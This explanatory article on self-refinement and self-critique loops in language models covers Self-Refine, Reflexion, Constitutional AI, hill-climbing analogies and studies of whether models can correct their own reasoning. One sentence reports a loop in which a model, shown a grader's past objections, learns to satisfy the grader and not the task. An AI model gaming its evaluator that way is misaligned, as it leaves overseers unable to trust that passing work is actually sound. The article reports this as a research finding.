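# Self-refinement and self-critique loops in language models: how they work, when they improve an answer and when they make it worse

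## What is a self-refinement loop, and in what sense does it climb a hill?

In a self-refinement loop, a language model (a program trained to produce text) writes an answer, criticises it, rewrites it in response, and then repeats the last two steps. The loop doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so it can improve only the text. People use these loops on computer code, translations, summaries, mathematical proofs and instructions for other models. Researchers often classify this procedure as "self-correction". In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define that term broadly as the use of language models to refine a model's responses at the time of use, with or without outside tools.

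### The parts of a loop

A loop needs a draft, a critique, a revision and a stopping rule. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first three with a small programming task, in which a model is asked for code that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. Its draft correctly adds the numbers one at a time in a for-loop. When prompted for feedback, the same model comments that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. Given the request, the draft and this critique, the model then writes its revision, a one-line function that returns n(n+1)/2. For N = 100, both versions give 5,050, but the draft takes about a hundred additions and the revision takes one addition, one multiplication and one division.

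One model fills every role here, and only the prompt changes. Write M for the model, x for the request, y₀ for the first draft, yₜ for the draft after t rounds and fₜ for the critique of that draft. The procedure is then

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

where the three p's are the prompts for drafting, criticising and revising. The last line contains the whole history of drafts and critiques, which Madaan and colleagues include so that the model can avoid repeating its earlier mistakes. Their prompts also ask for critiques that are specific, meaning that they point at particular phrases or lines, and actionable, meaning that they name a change likely to help. "Use the formula instead of the for-loop" is both. "Make it more efficient" is neither. Some procedures leave the critique out altogether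 and simply ask for a better version, an approach that Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on the number of rounds, which Madaan and colleagues set at four. The critique can also signal when to stop, for instance with a score. In *RESTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for model-written tests of web services, a second call to the same model takes the test and the output from running it, then returns either FINISH or REFINEMENT. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that builds question-answering tests for businesses, uses a deterministic validator (an ordinary program that always returns the same verdict on the same input) to decide when to stop, and caps the number of rounds in case the output never passes. A loop can also stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) measures the distance between consecutive versions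 and treats a sustained run of small distances as the end of the process.

### Hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is a general search method. It starts from a candidate solution and considers a neighbour, which is a slightly different candidate. It scores the neighbour and moves there only if the score is better, a check called the acceptance test. If we picture the score as height, the search walks uphill until no neighbouring point is higher.

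The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a delivery schedule with five activities, each of which needs a time slot. The score is the number of constraints the schedule breaks, so lower is better. A neighbour is a schedule in which one activity has moved to another slot. The starting schedule breaks three constraints. One move reduces the count to one, and no single move from there reduces it further. This schedule is a local optimum (a local maximum, when higher scores are better) because it scores better than all its neighbours, although a better schedule exists elsewhere. A method that accepted only improvements would stay there. The textbook's variant takes the best neighbour even when that neighbour is worse, and it goes through two schedules that each break two constraints before it reaches one that breaks none.

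There are standard ways out of this trap. The same textbook, in *4.7 Local Search*, distinguishes a random restart, which abandons the current candidate and begins again somewhere else, from a random walk, which mixes random steps in with the improving ones. Simulated annealing is a more gradual compromise. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{(\text{new score} - \text{old score})/T}$$

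where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls as the search goes on. At T = 1 a step that loses one point gets through about 37% of the time. At T = 0.25 the figure is about 2%, and the search has become nearly as strict as hill-climbing. *Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation* (2023) describes both methods at work on sentences: a program proposes an edit, a scoring function rates the result, and an acceptance rule decides.

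A refinement loop fits this picture fairly well. The draft is the climber's position and the revision is the proposed step. The critique supplies both a direction ("use the formula") and something like a score ("this is slow"), which classical hill-climbing keeps separate. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) reduces the whole family of methods to three operations: propose, evaluate, and accept or reject. On this account, a language model changes only the first. The classical algorithm perturbs a candidate at random, whereas the model bases its proposed change on diagnostics. One of Li's tasks is hill-climbing in the full sense. The candidate is a set of rules for telling malignant tumours from benign ones. The model rewrites the rules based on how they perform on the training cases, and the new rules are kept only if their accuracy on separate validation cases is strictly higher.

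*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to translations and other text, treating every possible output as a position in the search space. A separately trained model finds errors in the current output and rates their severity, and the refining model then samples a candidate. The experimenter chooses whether to always accept the candidate, accept it only if it scores better ("greedy uphill"), or use simulated annealing.

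### Where the comparison fails

Many refinement loops use the first of those settings. The basic Self-Refine algorithm replaces each draft with its revision and returns the last one. It has no acceptance test, so nothing prevents a step downhill. Suppose the model critiques the summing function again, recommends simpler notation, and replaces Python's whole-number division with ordinary division. The function now returns 5050.0 instead of 5050, and for very large N it returns a wrong total because of rounding. The loop cannot go back to the earlier version. Madaan and colleagues partly remedy this for tasks such as inventing acronyms, where a revision can improve one quality and worsen another. In those tasks the model also scores each quality numerically, and the scores guide the choice of output.

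Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, set the two designs side by side. They work in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. In standard refinement the next proof is whatever the model makes of the current proof sₜ and its compiler errors eₜ:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{REFINE}(s_t, e_t)$$

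A revision may repair one error and introduce another, or abandon a promising strategy, and over many rounds such losses can add up. Their alternative treats the revision as a proposal and keeps the better of the two:

$$s^*_{t+1} = \text{BETTER}(s^*_t, \text{REFINE}(s^*_t, e^*_t))$$

The asterisk marks the best proof so far. For code, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) similarly recommends carrying forward the best passing version and stopping as soon as the tests pass, because a loop instructed to keep improving can break an already correct program.

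An acceptance test is only as reliable as the score it uses. Two people who carefully count the conflicts in a delivery schedule will get the same number. In many loops, though, the score is the model's own opinion of its text, and the model may miss the same error when reading that it missed when writing. Often there is no number at all, and separate comments on two drafts don't establish which is better. Even BETTER, in Liu and colleagues' system, is a language model's judgement. The model reads both proofs with their compiler errors and picks the one that looks more likely to succeed after more work, so the height of the hill is partly a forecast.

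A plain hill-climber's next move depends only on its current position, but a model that sees its earlier drafts and critiques can revise the same text differently depending on that history. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that deliberately shows the model the grader's past objections during retries, and notes that this can lead the loop to satisfy the grader and not the task.

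The size of a step is also less clear in self-refinement. In the delivery example, neighbours differ by one time slot, but the for-loop and the formula share almost no code, and nobody told the model how much it could change. If one revision can turn a text into any other text, then every text is a neighbour of every other, and a local maximum is no different from a global one. In practice, the model's revisions are more limited. Li argues that a model's proposals cluster in a "conventional" region favoured by its training data. This gives the loop a rough neighbourhood, defined by what the model tends to write rather than by how many words change.

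Several designers of loops that improve a model's instructions have tried to limit the step size. *SkillOpt* (2026) limits the number of edits per step and, by default, shrinks that budget as the run proceeds, because unbounded rewrites can erase useful rules or overfit to a single failure. *SPLICE* (2026) divides the text into blocks, freezes some of them and treats the permitted edits as links in a finite graph, which restores a strict definition of "neighbour". These limits can still let the text change a lot because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a single edit can replace a large block and many small edits can add up.

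A loop can therefore also stop without reaching even a local maximum, which is a text that no neighbour outscores. It stops at a fixed point, a text that the model returns unchanged or almost unchanged. Fixed points are all local maxima only if the model proposes a change whenever a better neighbour exists, and there is no general reason to expect that. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* accordingly describes repeated revision as relaxation toward a region the model prefers, and says it is not suggesting that the process descends a gradient on an explicit objective.

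### Who judges, and whether a revision can fail

Two questions sort most loops: who judges the draft, and whether the loop can reject a worse revision.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model correcting its answer using only its own abilities. A model does this when it solves a school arithmetic problem, rereads its working on request and answers again. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as an interpreter's report that the summing function returned 54 for N = 10 when the test expected 55. It can also come from a search engine, a proof checker or a human reader. Reflexion, another early loop from 2023, gets external feedback from game environments and code interpreters.

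An oracle label is the known correct answer, supplied from outside the model, which an experimenter uses to decide when to stop the loop. If the correct answer is 5,050, the loop stops when the model answers 5,050 and otherwise continues. This matters because the model never gets another round in which it could change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model, and Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic.

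Some loops always replace the old answer with the revision, while others choose which version to keep. A loop that rejects a revision can still try again. In the system that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, the model receives the reason for a failed check and makes another attempt. After three failed attempts, the system restores the last good version of the text.

| Judge | Each revision replaces the draft | The loop can keep an earlier draft |
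|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Self-Refine in its basic form | Self-Refine with model-written scores to select an output |
| Something outside the model | Standard proof repair from compiler errors | Greedy uphill search in Xu and colleagues; the validation metric in Li |

Only the loops in the bottom right cell climb a hill using a score that the drafting model does not set. Loops in the cell above also climb, but they rely on the model's own judgment. Some systems fit both rows. In Liu and colleagues' prover, the compiler determines when a proof is finished, while a language model chooses which of two unfinished proofs to keep.

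### Asking again

Resampling is another way to use extra computation on a question. It means asking for a fresh answer without showing the model its earlier attempts, for example by deleting the failed summing function and submitting the original request again. It corresponds to a random restart in hill climbing. A loop can also include resampling. When several revisions in a row fail the acceptance test, Liu and colleagues' system draws new proofs from two different models and starts refining from the better one.

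Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes several independent answers and returns the most common. If five attempts at the sum from 1 to 100 give 5,050, 4,950, 5,050, 5,050 and 5,000, the vote returns 5,050. Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction, because it doesn't revise any answer. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call it parallel scaling, as opposed to sequential scaling, where each state builds on the one before. Parallel scaling succeeds when at least one sample is right and the combining method selects it. A plain vote needs answers that can match exactly, so it works for numbers but not for essays.

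Both alternatives are useful baselines because a loop takes several model calls. With separate calls for critique and revision, one round brings the total to three calls and two rounds bring it to five. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test compares a loop with methods that use the same amount of computation, not with a single first draft.

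## How do Self-Refine and Reflexion work, and what did they show?

In December 2022, a few months before Self-Refine and Reflexion appeared, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a critique-and-revision loop to produce training data in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests written to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They gave it a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and in its revision the model advised against the hacking.

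Each pair of instructions expressed one of 16 principles. The procedure ran four rounds per request, drawing a principle at random for each round, and the researchers then trained a new model on the revisions. They scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues also read the texts and found that the first revision removed most of the harm, and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious.

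In a test without the critique step, small models did worse, but large models did almost as well. The large model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. One likely reason large models managed without them is that the revision instruction already listed what to remove, which gave the model a clear criterion.

### Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues applied the same two steps, critique and revision, to ordinary tasks without training the model afterwards. Their loop runs for at most four rounds and normally returns the last draft. Only the revision prompt includes earlier drafts and critiques, so the model writes each critique from the current draft alone.

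Each of the three prompts uses worked examples to show the model its role. In the mathematics task, the model writes its solutions as short Python programs. One example asks for the price of a cup, given that twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each. The faulty draft gives a cup the same price as a plate. In the critique, the researchers checked the program block by block, marking the lines about plates as correct and the line about cups as wrong. The corrected program subtracts 1,200 from 36,000 and divides by 240, which gives $145.

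In two tasks, the procedure returns the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one. When the model invents acronyms, it also scores each one on five qualities, such as ease of pronunciation, for a total of up to 25 points. In one run the successive candidates were USTACCSF (11 points), TACC-SIM (17), TACCSF (12) and TACC-SIMF (17). The third candidate lost most of the second's gain, and keeping the highest scorer guards against such drops. The dialogue task uses ten qualities but leaves the first draft out of the comparison, so it cannot return the original reply even if that was better than every revision.

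### What Self-Refine gained

These are results from 2023, and newer models have long since replaced the ones that Madaan and colleagues tested. GPT-4 was the strongest of them, and its scores were:

| Task | What the score measures | One answer | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
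| Inventing acronyms | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Constrained generation (a sentence that must include 20 to 30 given words) | Coverage of the required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Code optimisation | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

In the dialogue test, a judge saw two replies to the same conversation, one from each method, and picked the better one. GPT-4's scores, 25.4 without refinement and 74.6 with it, are therefore shares of the judge's picks, not the percentage of replies that were good. Two equally good methods would each get about 50, so 50 is a better baseline for the 74.6 than 25.4 is. The average gain of about 20 points that the paper reports mixes such gaps between vote shares with gains in accuracy.

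The judge in these comparisons was a language model. Human judges also compared the replies in 100 of the conversations, without knowing which method produced each one. For GPT-4, they also favored refinement overall, preferring the refined reply in 54 cases and the original in 16, but they rated the other 30 as equal.

In sentiment reversal, the measured gain from Self-Refine depended heavily on what the judge was asked to assess. When the target was negative, a text classifier rated GPT-3.5's reviews as negative in 92% of cases with a single answer and 93.6% with Self-Refine. When the target was positive, both reached 100%. Yet in the preference test, the refined reviews won 30.4% of comparisons and the single answers won 8.8%. That test also rewarded vivid language, and the prompts pushed the loop towards it. One worked example in the prompts contains a critique that describes a review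 as already as negative as it can be, followed by a request for a more negative one. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to be in how strongly the reviews were worded.

GPT-4's gains were statistically significant on every task except mathematics. ChatGPT's gains were significant on four of the seven tasks, and GPT-3.5's on three.

### Rounds and critiques

Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, constrained generation scored 29.0 for the first draft and 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds, with each gain roughly half the size of the one before. Code optimisation rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. The paper gives a similar series for sentiment reversal, from 33.9 to 36.8, but the starting score is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the three models' unrefined scores average 8.

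To test whether the critique matters, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with a generic comment such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or removed it and simply asked for a revision. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller on code optimisation (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8) and acronyms (56.4, 54.0 and 48.0). A single answer from the same model scored 41.6 on acronyms, so asking for a revision without any critique accounted for 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained with specific critiques. Explicit guidance also helped a later model. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 44 points over unaided refinement when it had a checklist of what the answer should contain.

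The loop failed most clearly in mathematics. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good, so there was usually nothing to revise. Mathematical errors are harder to find than a missing word, which can be checked against a list, because a wrong step can look as plausible as a right one. When the researchers used the known answers to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1 to 68.9 and GPT-4's from 92.9 to 93.8, but most wrong solutions stayed wrong.

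Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful runs on code optimisation and mathematics. In 61% of the failures the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, and in another 33% it put the error in the wrong place. Only 6% came from a bad revision after a good critique. However, a third of the successes followed a partly wrong critique, so the model could sometimes repair a draft without a correct diagnosis. This matches what Bai and colleagues saw with harmful answers.

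Part of the gain might come from producing more text. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT write four independent answers and asked human judges to compare them with the refined one. The judges tended to prefer the refined answer to all four. This is good evidence that the critiques helped on the tasks tested, but it doesn't show how the loop compares with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

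The loop also needed a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, could write first drafts but often failed to produce a critique in the required form. Given a ready-made critique, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's answers to maths problems, the score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. This was still much worse than having ChatGPT start from scratch, since it solved about 75% of the same kind of problems on its own.

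### Reflexion

Reflexion addresses tasks in which a model can try, fail and try again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models with different prompts, while the evaluator can be an ordinary program. One round goes like this:

1. The actor attempts the task. The record of its reasoning, its actions and their results is called the trajectory.
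2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than "success" or "failure".
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The account goes into a memory that holds only the latest one to three reflections.
5. The environment resets, and the actor makes a new attempt with those reflections in its prompt.

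In symbols, for a task x and a memory mₜ,

$$\tau_t = M_a(x, m_t), \qquad r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$$

$$s_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \text{the latest } \Omega \text{ reflections in } (m_t, s_t)$$

where τₜ is the trajectory, rₜ the score, sₜ the written reflection and Ω the size of the memory. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the budget runs out.

In one example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household games, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it finds a mug on desk 1, where there is also a lamp, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. After failing, the agent writes in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On its second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. It still picks up the mug first, so the advice about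 the order made no difference. It succeeds because it learned the lamp's location from the first attempt.

Self-Refine edits an output, whereas Reflexion edits the notes that guide a new attempt. Once a game has reset, the model can't go back and change an action in the middle of the sequence, but a note can carry information into the next attempt. The distinction is less sharp for programming, where Reflexion also revises a draft, since the actor's prompt contains its previous program and the test results along with the reflection.

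Reflexion is an unusual form of hill-climbing because, if the evaluator reports only success or failure, the score can't show whether one failed attempt came closer than another. Only the written reflection can indicate how to improve, so Shinn and colleagues compare it to a gradient, the mathematical quantity that points uphill. The loop also doesn't test whether a reflection helps before keeping it, so one that makes the next attempt worse stays in memory until newer ones replace it.

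### What Reflexion gained, and who was judging

The evaluator differed from task to task, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing which one was in use.

| Task | Evaluator | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household games | A simple rule that detects repetition and long runs | 22 points lower | 130 of 134 |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 searching Wikipedia | Exact match with the known answer | 39% | 51% |
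| HotPotQA, GPT-4 with the relevant text supplied | Exact match with the known answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | Tests written by the model | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, Python programming | Tests written by the model | 80% | 77% |
| LeetcodeHard, 40 difficult programming problems | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15% |

In ALFWorld, the game signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. The rule therefore triggered a reflection if the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the evaluator, but the figure of 130 comes from the rule. That figure counts every task solved in any of 12 consecutive trials. The comparison agent, which had the same resets but no reflections, stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. Its most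 common mistake was acting as though it held an object it had never picked up. Reflections removed almost all of these failures.

HotPotQA asks questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Reflexion's evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one, called an oracle label. This feedback can reveal the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model answers Doherty and is told this is wrong. On the next attempt it counts seven bands for each musician, but answers Craig and is marked correct. Huang and colleagues later objected to this use of oracle labels, and traced Self-Refine's gain on constrained generation to a weak prompt for the first draft.

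The most direct test of the reflection itself was also on HotPotQA. One version of the agent retried with its last attempt in the prompt, and another retried with both that attempt and the written reflection. The reflection added 8 percentage points. Both versions used the same evaluator, so the oracle label alone can't explain the difference, but it amounts to only about eight of the 100 questions.

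### Programs and self-written tests

In Reflexion's programming experiments, the model checks its program during the loop with up to six tests it writes itself, rather than with known answers. It reflects if any tests fail, then submits one final program to the benchmark's hidden tests. With this method, it solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 with a single answer. On LeetcodeHard, it solved six of 40 problems, up from three.

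Reflexion slightly lowered accuracy on MBPP, another set of Python problems, and Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the tests the model wrote for itself. Programs that passed all of these tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it without reflecting on the error.

The opposite mistake, in which a correct program fails the model's own tests, was more common. Of the programs that failed, 59% were correct on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval, so the loop often prompted the model to repair correct programs. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful, because the agent may recognise during reflection that the test is wrong and leave the program alone.

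A further experiment measured the effects of the tests and the written reflections separately, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust, a stricter programming language. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single answer and 68% with full Reflexion. With tests but no reflection, it stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already right and went on to make harmful edits. Each 8-point gap is only four problems, so the experiment suggests that both parts are needed but does not prove it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on school mathematics across a range of later models, where Reflexion lowered accuracy by about 19 points without external tools and raised it by about 3 with them.

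### Where the notes stop helping

Like Self-Refine, Reflexion did not help a weak model. StarChat-beta, an open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it. Even a strong model could get stuck, as happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They suggest that the shop's search engine needs more varied queries than the agent tried. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the game's text shows the agent what it can do next. More generally, they warn that Reflexion has no formal guarantee of success and can settle in a local optimum.

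Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) show in *VRL-Bench* how notes can cause this. In one WebShop task, a plain retry succeeded on the second attempt because the agent looked at a different product. With a reflection on the first failure in its prompt, the agent was still failing on the sixth. They also reran the HotPotQA experiment with GPT-4o-mini. In the original paper, plain retries never corrected an answer that the agent first got wrong. In the rerun, they raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and reflection reached 49%. On ALFWorld, their best schedule for showing the notes hid them about a quarter of the time, which let the agent explore while still using what it had learned.

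An agent's notes on a failed attempt seem to help more when the agent is told what was wrong with it. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests current models on designing optimisation algorithms, gives the agent a judge's reasons for rejecting an attempt. In 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection succeeded in 94 and one fresh retry succeeded in 67, although the agent with reflection could also see its previous program.

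## Can a model correct its own reasoning without outside feedback?

Neither Self-Refine's results in mathematics nor Reflexion's in question answering show that a model can catch mistakes in its own reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested this ability, called intrinsic self-correction, in 2023. They begin by asking why a model wouldn't give the correct answer in the first place if it can correct itself.

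### A test with and without the answers

They used three sets of questions: 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 HotPotQA questions, this time without access to Wikipedia. After the model answered each question, the researchers prompted it with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." It then answered again, taking into account the problems it had reported. They allowed up to two rounds of this. GPT-3.5 answered every question, but to limit costs, the researchers gave GPT-4 only 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the two larger sets.

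Huang and colleagues ran the loop with oracle labels, then without them, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | With labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
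| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Self-correction raised scores only when it used labels, and then it raised all of them. Without labels, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5 to 89.0, a difference of 13 problems out of 200, and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved in a single round.

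Even the gains with labels are weak evidence of better reasoning. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a label showing that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option. Guessing at random among the remaining four, and then among the remaining three, would correct half of the wrong answers on average. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

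Without labels to show which answers were correct, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. In one problem that it corrected, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model's draft subtracts the absent guests a second time and gives $18, and its review corrects the total to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at $5 for four. The draft correctly gives $75, but the model's review reports a mistake in it, and the final answer is wrong.

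An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on two other models. The gentlest was an instruction to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why. With it, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one problem in 200. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds with the same wording. No wording raised accuracy after either round, but the harm varied greatly, and the result for GPT-4-Turbo is closer to no benefit than to damage.

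Huang and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's first answer is already about the best it can give. Asking it to review that answer adds no information about the problem, but the extra text in the prompt can bias the model towards a different answer. The effect is strongest on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a model reviewing its answer can easily switch to one of them.

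### Three objections to earlier successes

If models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, earlier reports of success need another explanation. Huang and colleagues attribute some of them to the use of oracle labels. Reflexion relied on these labels, and so did a similar method called RCI in its tests on mathematics and everyday knowledge.

Huang and colleagues trace some reported gains to comparisons between methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Huang and colleagues ran a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and compared it with majority voting over the same number of responses. Debate scored 83.2 with six responses and 83.0 with nine, while voting scored 85.3 and 88.2. Debate did improve on the 76.7 scored by a single answer,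 but apparently because it samples several answers and moves towards agreement, which voting does more reliably.

The remaining objection concerns weak first prompts. In Self-Refine's constrained generation task, the first prompt didn't clearly require all the given words to appear, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts with a newer version of GPT-3.5, and coverage of the words rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls. When they added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the words, the first draft scored 81.8 in a single call, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1.

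In response to objections like these, Kamoi and colleagues proposed that experiments start from the "best-possible" first answer, written with as much effort and information as is available for the revision. A system that consults a search engine only while revising doesn't meet this standard, because it could have searched before answering. A code interpreter is different because it needs a program to run, so it can't easily help with the first draft. Their survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. It also found that researchers seldom compared self-correction with strong alternatives such as voting, so it was unclear whether self-correction justified the extra computation even where it worked. They identified the critique as the main weakness.

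### Finding an error and fixing it

A correction can fail because the model doesn't notice the error or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing nested brackets. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket puzzles, a program did most of the marking.

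A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer. For example, one solution for sorting the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but its final list includes the word and is correct.

The researchers asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy. PaLM 2 was right at most 24.7% of the time, on solutions it had written itself. The models' verdicts were also a poor guide to whether the final answer was right. On a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86 when it checked each step with a yes or no, while calling every answer wrong would have scored 78.

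More thorough checking didn't solve the problem. When the models examined each step separately and wrote out their reasoning, they were much more likely to report an error in a flawless solution than when they judged the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra check gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. If so, the same is true of every new critique in a self-refinement loop.

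To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a known error, the researchers gave it the true location of the first mistake. The model went back to that step, generated up to eight replacements, stopping when one differed from the faulty step, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
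|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, which supports the view that detection is a major obstacle. "Can correct them" overstates the result, though, because most wrong answers stayed wrong even with this help. The model also tried again from a well-chosen point without seeing a critique, which is closer to resampling than to revision. The losses are rough figures, since four of the puzzles had only 45 solutions with right answers, so a 6.7% loss is three solutions.

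Whether such a procedure raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right beforehand. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, if wrong answers were fixed and right answers lost at the rates seen in the object-tracking task, a model's accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated less reliable error detectors by supplying the true location of the error only some of the time. For most puzzles, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers lost once the detector was correct in about 60% to 70% of cases. GPT-4 located errors correctly in 52.9% of cases, which is below that range.

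### The same error in someone else's words

A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the necessary knowledge.

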